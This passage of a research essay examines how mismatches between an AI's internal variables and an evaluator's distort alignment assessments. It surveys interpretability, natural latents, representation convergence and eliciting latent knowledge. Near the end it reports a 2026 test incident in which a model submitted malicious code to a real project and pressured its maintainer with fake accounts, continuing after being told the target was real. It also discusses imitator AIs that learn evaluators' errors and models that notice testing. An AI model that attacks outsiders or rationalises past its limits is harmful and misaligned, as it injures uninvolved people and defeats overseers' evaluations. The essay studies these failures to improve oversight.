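### Starting without a hypothesis

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the variables from the activations alone. They assume that many neurons influence each other through a small number of hidden factors. They also assume that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds into no other factor, and at least one that no other factor influences. They prove that, under these assumptions, there is only one way to divide the connections among the factors, apart from the order of the factors.

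If the assumptions hold, this rules out mixtures like the sum and difference of P and Q. Without further assumptions, it doesn't fix the scale of each factor, so a factor could be a temperature or any one-to-one relabelling of it.

Saulus and colleagues tested the method on five small networks that had learned to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. People usually check this by asking whether the number is even and its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The method looked for three factors among the 96 neurons. On a measure of statistical dependence from 0 to 1, the factors averaged 0.72 for ideas related to the task and 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor tracked evenness closely, with an average correlation of 0.80. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on the dependence measure. They point out that this could mean the networks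 use another method that works for numbers up to a million.

This is the most direct attempt to take variables from the network itself, but the researchers still chose how many factors to find. They also interpreted the factors by comparing them with their own list of ideas. If a factor matched nothing on the list, it would be hard to tell whether it was one of the network's variables or a failure of the method.

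### Features or neurons?

These searches also depend on what researchers treat as the basic units of a network. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The standard explanation was that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some hoped these features would form a unique and complete list of the model's basic concepts.

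Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give good evidence against this hope. By combining features from autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that the lists are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. To take an invented example, a feature for "statins" might combine "drug" and "cholesterol". They suggest that researchers either look for basic units in some other way or choose the autoencoder size that suits the task. An evaluator who chooses a size is also choosing how finely to describe the system's concepts.

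More recent evidence is more favorable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in one common type of layer describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They accept that a network's concepts need not correspond to single neurons, but used the finding to build a method for tracing a model's computations through its neurons.

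If this holds widely, it will help with the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, because an evaluator who works with neurons as they are has no flexible map to tune. But neurons may not suit every part of a network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire expects different tools to work best in different places. The same discussion describes vision models that represent a rabbit in several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. This structure might help an evaluator distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", which Quine's linguist couldn't do.

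Even when a neuron has one main function, researchers still have to decide how to describe it. A neuron that responds to bleach and lye, for example, could represent corrosive products, strong alkalis or things that are dangerous to swallow.

### Translating activations into words

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic. Lindsey explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more important to inspect their activations directly. Investigating unwanted behaviour also often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

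The Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts a model represents at a given layer, based on the effects of small changes in that layer's activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that discards groups of activations with poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original lens did.

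An evaluator using such a lens doesn't have to name the variables in advance, which is an advantage over a probe trained on "takes the drug" and "does not take the drug". But the lens still outputs human words. If a model has a variable that no word describes well, the lens may show a loosely related word or nothing useful. A filter for spurious words could also remove a strange word that was the best available clue to that variable.

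A familiar word can also hide a distinction. Suppose the greenhouse AI can see what is in each pot, and the lens shows "compost" for both leaf mould and manure. The evaluator tells the AI that they may have taken the seed out of a pot, and that there is a 70% chance it is still there. The AI then estimates a 63% chance of a seedling with leaf mould and a 42% chance with manure, so it guesses "seedling" for the first and "no seedling" for the second. If the evaluator copies the activity labelled "compost" from the manure run into the leaf mould run and the guess changes, that one word covers at least two states that the AI treats differently.

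## Do AI systems and people arrive at the same variables?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that the structure of the world leads many different minds to roughly the same concepts. Evaluators would have a much easier job if AI systems tended to settle on the variables that people already use. This convergence would make sense if, as David Lewis thought, some properties are objectively more natural than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world much as adults do. AI models also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

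### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when we can be sure of working out one agent's variables from another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but explain them with different latent variables, meaning variables that nobody observes directly. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know its value, one set of observations tells us nothing more about the other.
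- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough on its own to work out its value.

For example, suppose a gardener fills two greenhouse trays from one unlabelled bag, which contains either leaf mould or manure, and sows 100 seeds in each tray. In leaf mould 90% of seeds sprout, and in manure 60% do. The kind of compost meets both conditions, at least approximately. Once we know which compost the bag held, counting the seedlings in one tray doesn't help us predict the number in the other. We can also work out the kind of compost from either tray alone. If we guess "leaf mould" when 77 or more seedlings come up and "manure" otherwise, we will be wrong less than once in a thousand bags.

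Suppose an evaluator thinks in terms of leaf mould and manure, and an AI uses a different variable, such as the smell of the bag. The theorem implies that the evaluator can work out the kind of compost from the AI's variable, as long as the AI makes the same predictions about the trays as the evaluator and its variable fully explains why the trays resemble each other. The AI's variable must then contain all the information that one tray gives about the other, including the kind of compost. An AI that treated all compost alike would make different predictions, because it wouldn't expect a good tray to go with another good tray.

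Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The AI may use the complete record of one tray as its variable, since someone who has that record can't learn anything more about the other tray by examining the first. The evaluator's variable therefore has to be recoverable from either tray alone. It wouldn't be recoverable if each tray held a single seed, because one seedling could have grown in either kind of compost.

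The theorem tolerates small errors in the conditions, but it requires the two agents to make the same predictions and divide the observations into the same parts. Some sets of observations have no useful natural latent. Even if we can work out the kind of compost from the AI's variable, the AI may never do so itself. For example, it might store the complete record of a tray but never use it to tell leaf mould from manure. The two conditions also concern only observations, so they don't determine what the AI expects to happen if someone intervenes.

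Wentworth and Lorell suggest why many systems might use natural latents in practice. A natural latent is the least information a system needs to pass on to predict one set of observations from another, which suits a system with limited capacity. A system can also recover it from any one of its inputs, which helps when inputs are unreliable. These arguments are informal, so we need evidence from actual models.

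### Are models' representations becoming more alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as AI models become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare a vision model with a language model using captioned pictures. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures. For each one, we list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten whose captions the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of pictures that the two lists have in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, and a perfect match would score 1.

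Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better, though the alignment score only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences left to explain. They expect convergence because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best ones, and training favours simple solutions. They limit this prediction to systems trained for many tasks and acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like AI could be producing some of the similarity.

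Later work shows that the answer depends on how we measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusted the scores for similarity that would arise by chance. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the overlap between nearest neighbours still grows with model size after this adjustment, but the growth in another common measure, which compares the whole layout of the data, largely disappears. Larger models may therefore agree more about which things are most alike without agreeing more about how all the things relate to one another.

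*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used this whole-layout measure on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Because models that have learned nothing look more alike than trained ones on this measure, it can't be a good test of shared knowledge by itself. The paper's interpretation is that language models come to represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. It compares them to mammals, whose brains process edges and shapes similarly at first but use the results very differently.

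*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data as well as the model, so the model alone probably can't explain the similarity. A poor choice of test cases can hide real differences, just as a poor choice of labelling system can.

### Similarity has no direction

Even a perfect match between representations would not show that two systems have the same causal beliefs. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence helps to explain why. They describe an idealised world in which certain learning methods all arrive at representations where the similarity between two observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

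log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

This measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, people carry umbrellas on 15% of days, and both happen on 12% of days. People carry umbrellas on 60% of rainy days, four times the overall rate, and it rains on 80% of umbrella days, also four times the overall rate. Because the result is the same in both directions, it can't show whether rain causes people to carry umbrellas or the reverse.

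In the blood pressure drug example, two models could likewise represent "takes the drug" and "high blood pressure" as similar to the same degree, even if one predicted that the drug raises blood pressure and the other predicted that it lowers it.

Convergence would still help an evaluator, because the system would be more likely to have some variable close to the one in the evaluator's question. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence so far is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To establish what those structures represent, the paper recommends studying how they function in the whole system as it performs tasks. One way to do this is to swap activations between runs.

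### Predicting orbits without Newton's forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on mass and distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model that predicts orbits had learned to use Newton's variables.

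Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The model predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a few examples of each of several new tasks. How it generalised from so few examples is evidence of which variables it relies on. If it used masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it should easily learn simple functions of those quantities. In 100 such tasks it generalised poorly, often giving similar predictions for solar systems in very different states and different predictions for ones in very similar states.

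Next they tested forces directly. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training examples, and its predictions of the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five different samples they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

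An evaluator who saw only the model's near-perfect orbit predictions might have concluded that it believed in gravity, and would then have badly misjudged its predictions of forces. But the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the training data contained almost no information about the planets' masses, which the comparison model was given. The simulation left out the pull between planets, and a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The model's failure to predict the strength of the force is therefore less surprising. It may lack a variable for a planet's mass because representing mass would hardly have improved its orbit predictions.

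The same study gives a clue about what models use instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several models on records of the board game Othello and asked them to reconstruct the board. The models often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board they produced frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They also tended to treat different boards alike when the legal next moves were the same. A variable that groups such boards together loses nothing for predicting the next legal move, though it would be a poor variable for working out who is winning.

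These results don't refute either of the main arguments for expecting AI systems to share our variables. Huh and colleagues make no claim about models trained for one narrow task. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that keep choosing well after interventions, and the training here included no interventions on the planets.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers evidence on both sides. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from its network. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people, so this is better evidence of convergence than finding human concepts in a model trained on human writing.

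Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered, and searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept, which they kept only if it was useful enough to teach to another program. To test this, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

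They also needed a definition of novelty that didn't rely on anyone's opinion. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. Then they tried to reconstruct each candidate concept by combining patterns from one set at a time. A concept counted as novel if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, however many patterns they used. This test removed a further 27.1% of the candidates. By this definition, a novel concept can still be an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas.

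Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
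| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That advance left Black's king weak enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The players described some of AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

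Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which is fair with only four participants. It also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. Still, it is reasonable evidence that some machine concepts lie outside human practice and that experts can learn them. The grandmasters never received a name or definition for any concept. Evaluators might likewise learn to predict how an AI applies an unfamiliar category before they can say what it is.

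### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue against naming such a category with the nearest existing word, because a familiar word encourages us to assume that the machine's concept is the same as ours. Their example is a neuron that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity went together with how positive a text was. They would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has yet worked out. An evaluator could do the same for the labelling system that left the warning off corrosive powders, and report that the system believes "M-corrosive" products injure skin.

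They also think a good new word should be general enough to be used often but specific enough to be informative. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, because people don't yet understand how to do the things that only machines can do. They therefore reject the idea that larger models will remove the need for new words. Their expectation seems plausible for chess, although the grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn at least some of these concepts.

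In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They added an invented word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until using it in a request produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They did this for seven kinds of answer, including long, flattering and incorrect ones. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

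They then asked Gemma what its new words meant. To check each explanation, they substituted it for the word in a request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Longer descriptions, which another model summarised from Gemma's replies, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the most common one-word synonyms.

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model. The two models seem to share a meaning of "lack" that people don't. Both come from Google, so similar training may be the reason. An evaluator who saw "lack" when using a lens to translate activations into words could easily misread it.

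In these experiments, the researchers mostly chose human concepts, such as brevity and flattery. The closest to a machine concept was "an answer to which a Gemini model gives a higher probability". With a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead. But the learner was another model, so the experiments didn't test whether a new word can help people learn a machine's concept, which is the part of the proposal that matters most to an evaluator.

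### Does agreement carry over to other subjects?

An evaluator who finds that a system shares one of their variables can't assume that it shares the others. Even AlphaZero, which only plays chess, has both human concepts and unfamiliar ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in another chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. An evaluator who looked only at the early layers would have overestimated how much the model's play depends on those concepts.

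The theory of natural latents also suggests that people and AI systems will share some variables but not others. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature of the rest. The severity of an illness is probably less natural, because a patient's cough and blood test may each indicate it only roughly, in which case the redundancy condition would fail. A doctor and an AI could then predict the same symptoms equally well while dividing patients up differently.

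AI systems and people seem most likely to share variables on subjects that people have written about extensively, if the system learned from that writing and uses it for many tasks. A language model trained on thousands of medical papers probably has a variable close to "blood pressure". If a hospital then trains it by trial and error to allocate beds, the model may also develop a category of patient that no doctor has used. Checking that the model uses "blood pressure" correctly would not reveal that category.

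## How does a mismatch of variables distort an alignment assessment?

A hospital AI that sorts patients into a category of its own could answer every question about blood pressure correctly and still treat people in ways its developers did not expect. The developers should learn of this in time from an alignment assessment, but they may not if nobody notices that the evaluator's variables differ from the system's, which is called an ontology mismatch.

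*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes the best-known version of this problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's model of the vault might include the theft, while the people watching see nothing wrong. So they want to train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

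People can only grade the answers they can check. On those questions, a reporter that reports what the AI knows and one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe both get full marks. If a thief later fools the camera, the first will report the theft, while the second will report that nothing is missing.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also worried that the AI's model might not contain the concepts people ask about. Suppose the AI tracks only the weight on the pedestal and the light that reaches the camera. Swapping the diamond for glass of the same weight and sparkle changes nothing in its model, so an honest reporter couldn't tell us whether the diamond was still there. The imitator could still answer, because a person's own variables are enough to predict what that person will say. A mismatch may therefore make training more likely to produce the imitator.

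### Can perfect feedback produce an honest AI?

Friedl and colleagues formalized the first of these worries as a theorem. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI could have learned to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These two AIs differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

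The theorem concerns training that rewards an answer when it matches the best guess of an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method does not favour any of the AIs that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. So even with perfect feedback, no feedback-based method that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI.

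The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer wrongly approves 20 of 1,000 training programs because they share a subtle bug. An honest AI that spots the bug scores 980 points, while an imitator that has learned to predict the engineer's mistakes scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that performs as well as possible in this situation is an imitator.

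The result doesn't rule out honest AI. The same paper shows that honest and truthful answers coincide for a capable enough AI with enough information, so rewarding correct answers encourages honesty where the evaluator can recognise them. The theorem also doesn't cover training methods that use more than the AI's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using its internal states to provide feedback.

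### What counts as honest when the variables differ?

An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI's model makes most probable for the variable in the question. The theorem assumes that the model contains this variable. If it doesn't, there may be no most probable value.

Sometimes the mismatch is easy to resolve. A heating controller that stores only the outdoor temperature and the indoor–outdoor difference can add them to answer a question about the room's temperature. But suppose a greenhouse AI that treats all compost alike is asked whether a pot contains leaf mould. Its model assigns no probability to leaf mould, so no answer counts as honest or dishonest under the definition of honesty. The AI may answer anyway, perhaps by repeating what gardeners usually say. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would mean in such a case.

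Under this definition, the honest answer also depends on how finely the question divides the options, even if the AI has all the relevant variables. Suppose another greenhouse AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a pot contains plain soil, a 35% chance of leaf mould and a 25% chance of manure. If the evaluator asks "Is it soil, leaf mould or manure?", the honest answer is "soil". If the evaluator asks "Is it soil or compost?", the honest answer is "compost", because leaf mould and manure together have a 60% chance. An evaluator who compared the two answers might suspect a lie, although both reflect the same belief.

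### Goals that depend on old variables

A system can also replace its variables after an assessment. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it can't plan until it settles what the goal now means.

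For example, the diet AI starts with the goal of lowering total cholesterol, and every diet it can recommend changes LDL by three units for each unit it changes HDL. Once it learns to model LDL and HDL separately, its goal could be to lower the total, to lower LDL, or to lower the risk score, which goes up with LDL and down with HDL. All three goals rank the diets in the same order, but they lead to different advice about a new drug that raises HDL by 10 units and doesn't change LDL. An AI with the first goal would avoid the drug, one with the second would be indifferent to it, and one with the third would recommend it.

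An assessment of the original AI would have correctly found that it wanted lower cholesterol, but that doesn't determine what it would do with the drug. De Blanc considered translating a goal by matching old states with new ones so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both models. That method wouldn't help choose among the three goals here, because the only actions are diets, and all three goals fit the diets equally well.

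### Translating between people's features and an AI's

People who judge an AI's behaviour also rely on their own variables, and may misperceive what the AI did. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching such feedback to what the person *believes* happened. They call the set of features that a person uses, together with how strongly each is present in a given course of events, the person's ontology. The person's judgement is then

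feedback = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much the person values it)

where the sum runs over all the features. Suppose a person values a grasp at g points and each second of delay at s points. They believe that they saw a grasp that took two seconds, and give it 8 points, so g + 2s = 8. Someone who ignored the person's mistake would conclude that holding the hand in front of a ball is worth 8 points.

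One judgement doesn't determine the person's values, since g could be 10 with s at −1, or 8 with s at 0. If the person also gives 6 points to what they believe is a four-second grasp, then g + 4s = 6, which only the first pair satisfies. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features the person believes they observed linearly span all the combinations that can occur.

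In practice, nobody has a list of a person's features. Lang and Forré show that a different list will do if a linear translation (one that uses weighted sums) turns its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observed. For example, we can get total cholesterol by adding LDL and HDL. But if an AI has separate yes-or-no features for "corrosive" and "liquid", no weighted sum of the two will be 1 for corrosive liquids and 0 for everything else.

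One tentative suggestion is to take the list of variables from a large AI model's internal features, which would make the model's ontology useful for interpreting human feedback. This is a promising way to deal with mismatch when the aim is to learn what people value. It helps less with eliciting an AI's causal beliefs, because a translation between the person's ontology and the AI's can exist even if the AI doesn't use the person's feature in its decisions.

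### Five errors

Suppose a hospital trains an AI to decide when patients can go home, and scores each decision by whether the patient returns to the same hospital within 30 days. The AI comes to rely on a variable for that outcome. The doctors evaluating the AI think instead about whether a patient's health will get worse at home. These two variables usually match, but each of the following errors can occur when they don't.

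The evaluators may credit the AI with a belief it lacks. For example, they see it keep a woman with pneumonia on the ward and record that it believes going home would endanger her. The AI only expects her to come back to this hospital. It would discharge an equally sick patient who lives next door to another hospital, because that patient would probably go there instead.

Evaluators may also miss a belief the AI has. When they ask whether a patient's address affects recovery, the AI says no, and they stop considering addresses. But the AI expects patients who live far away to go to a different hospital if they fall ill again, so it discharges them early. The evaluators miss this because none of their questions mentioned returning to the hospital.

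A description whose variables are coarser or finer than the AI's own can fit every test and still predict wrongly in new cases. Suppose evaluators conclude that the AI cares about returns to hospital, and report that it keeps any patient who would otherwise come back. They tested it on a ward where complications appear within days. On another ward, where complications take six weeks to appear, the AI sends patients home too soon because it doesn't count a return on day 42.

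A truthful answer can look like deception if the AI uses a word differently from the person asking. Suppose a doctor asks how a discharged patient is doing, and the AI replies "well". The doctor later discovers that the AI had already received a message that another hospital had admitted the patient. If the AI uses "well" to mean "hasn't come back to this hospital", its answer was true. The hospital still has a serious problem to fix, but punishing the AI for lying might not teach it what doctors mean by "well".

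Finally, agreement on a broad word such as "harm" can be falsely reassuring. The AI says that a hospital should never discharge patients if doing so would harm them, and it agrees with the doctors about which of 200 past discharges were harmful. But every patient in those cases who got worse returned to the hospital, so the AI may be treating harm as a return to the hospital. If so, it would not count a patient's death at home as harm.

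### Do formal definitions of intention and harm avoid the problem?

An evaluator might try to avoid vague words by using a mathematical definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a counterfactual test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Suppose the hospital AI discharges a patient to free a bed for an emergency. If a free bed had been guaranteed, the AI would have kept the patient, so it intended to free a bed. If the patient had been certain to go without treatment, the AI would still have discharged him to get the bed, so it did not intend to leave him untreated. Now suppose the evaluator combines these outcomes into a single variable, "a bed is free and this patient is without treatment". If that combined outcome had been guaranteed,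 the AI would have had nothing to gain by discharging him. According to the test, it therefore intended an outcome that includes leaving a patient without treatment, even though its goals and expectations are the same as in the first analysis.

Measured harm also depends on the choice of variables. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as how much worse someone's outcome is than it would have been under a default action. Suppose an AI discharges a patient, who then gets worse at home and goes to another hospital. If we score his health, he might be at 5 out of 10, compared with 8 if the AI had kept him on the ward, so the discharge did 3 points of harm. If we record only whether he returned to the first hospital, the outcome is "no" either way, so the discharge counts as harmless.

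Both definitions are still useful because they make evaluators write down their variables. But evaluators can't use the definitions to determine whether those variables are the ones that guide the AI.

### An AI attacks a real person during a test

A recent incident shows how hard it can be to explain a difference between what an AI says and what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested several AI models' hacking skills by asking them to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

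In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", but in August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute didn't yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

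Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed its misleading descriptions of real people, and added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they clarified that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, that he was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued the task from the edited summary, while another AI simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.

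The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the situation separately. After about four clarifications on average, it was more likely than not to say that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But the clarifications didn't reduce its attacks, and with all 16 it continued in all 25 runs. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

An evaluator who asked only about harm would have been badly misled, because Mythos 5's agreement with the evaluators about what was harmful did not predict its conduct.

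The wording of the question also affected the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of the seven models in their main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said it would. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and conduct. For the other three of those six, an evaluator could have reported a serious inconsistency or almost none, depending on which variable the question used.

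The institute's larger set of tests shows how an evaluator could credit a model with a belief it lacks. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller, even though its behavior, like that of Opus 5.5, suggests that it considers attacking wrong.

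### Was it a mismatch?

Ontology mismatch could explain why Mythos 5 said one thing and did another. It may have answered questions based on whether a real person would be harmed, but acted based on something else, such as whether anyone had expressly forbidden the attack. The clarifications changed what it said about harm but not what it did, whereas the explicit prohibition stopped most attacks.

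There are several other explanations, and none of them requires a mismatch.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch: its conduct depended on a different variable | Only the explicit prohibition stopped most attacks | Its reasoning often discussed whether the maintainer was real |
| Motivated reasoning: it favoured conclusions that let it continue | Its invalid arguments all supported "simulated" | Many attacks included no reasoning about harm |
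| Preferences: it expected harm but cared more about the task | It said the attack would cause harm and attacked anyway | If so, it had less need to argue that the maintainer was simulated |
| Different beliefs in different contexts | Its answers in separate questioning didn't match its conduct | This alone doesn't explain why its invalid arguments were so one-sided |

Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, and they have good evidence for it. They listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In about 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use one. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was released in June of that year.

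As its attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. In 18 of 25 runs, another AI judged that what Mythos 5 observed counted against a link between the maintainer and the test, and in only one did it judge that the observations favoured a link. When the researchers had models investigate the question for several turns before answering, Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models usually did.

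They also suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This could be true alongside motivated reasoning. If it is, there may be no single answer to what Mythos 5 "really" believed about the maintainer, because the model may have relied on different beliefs when working on the task than when answering questions.

A simple mismatch seems less likely, because Mythos 5 did use the distinction between real and simulated people in its reasoning. More plausibly, it drew the distinction in an unusual place, perhaps by counting anyone who offered a route to the hidden data as part of the exercise. It sometimes argued that the exercise must have a solution and that this was the only route it had found, so the organisers must have planned it. But someone who wanted to justify an attack could argue the same way, so we can't tell from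 this argument whether Mythos 5 was using an unusual category or engaging in motivated reasoning.

The available data can't settle the matter. The researchers relied on the models' behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, and they note that they can't verify the last two. They also lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Their clarifications were all about the evaluators' variables, such as whether the maintainer was real and whether he was an authorised target. If there is a mismatch, the attack rate should change when someone changes the variable that Mythos 5 actually uses. Apart from the prohibition, the experiments offer little evidence of what that variable might be.

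### What does it mean for an AI to think it is being tested?

AI models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. The incidents of 2026 show that "being tested" covers several different situations, so a single yes-or-no variable does not capture what a model believes about being tested.

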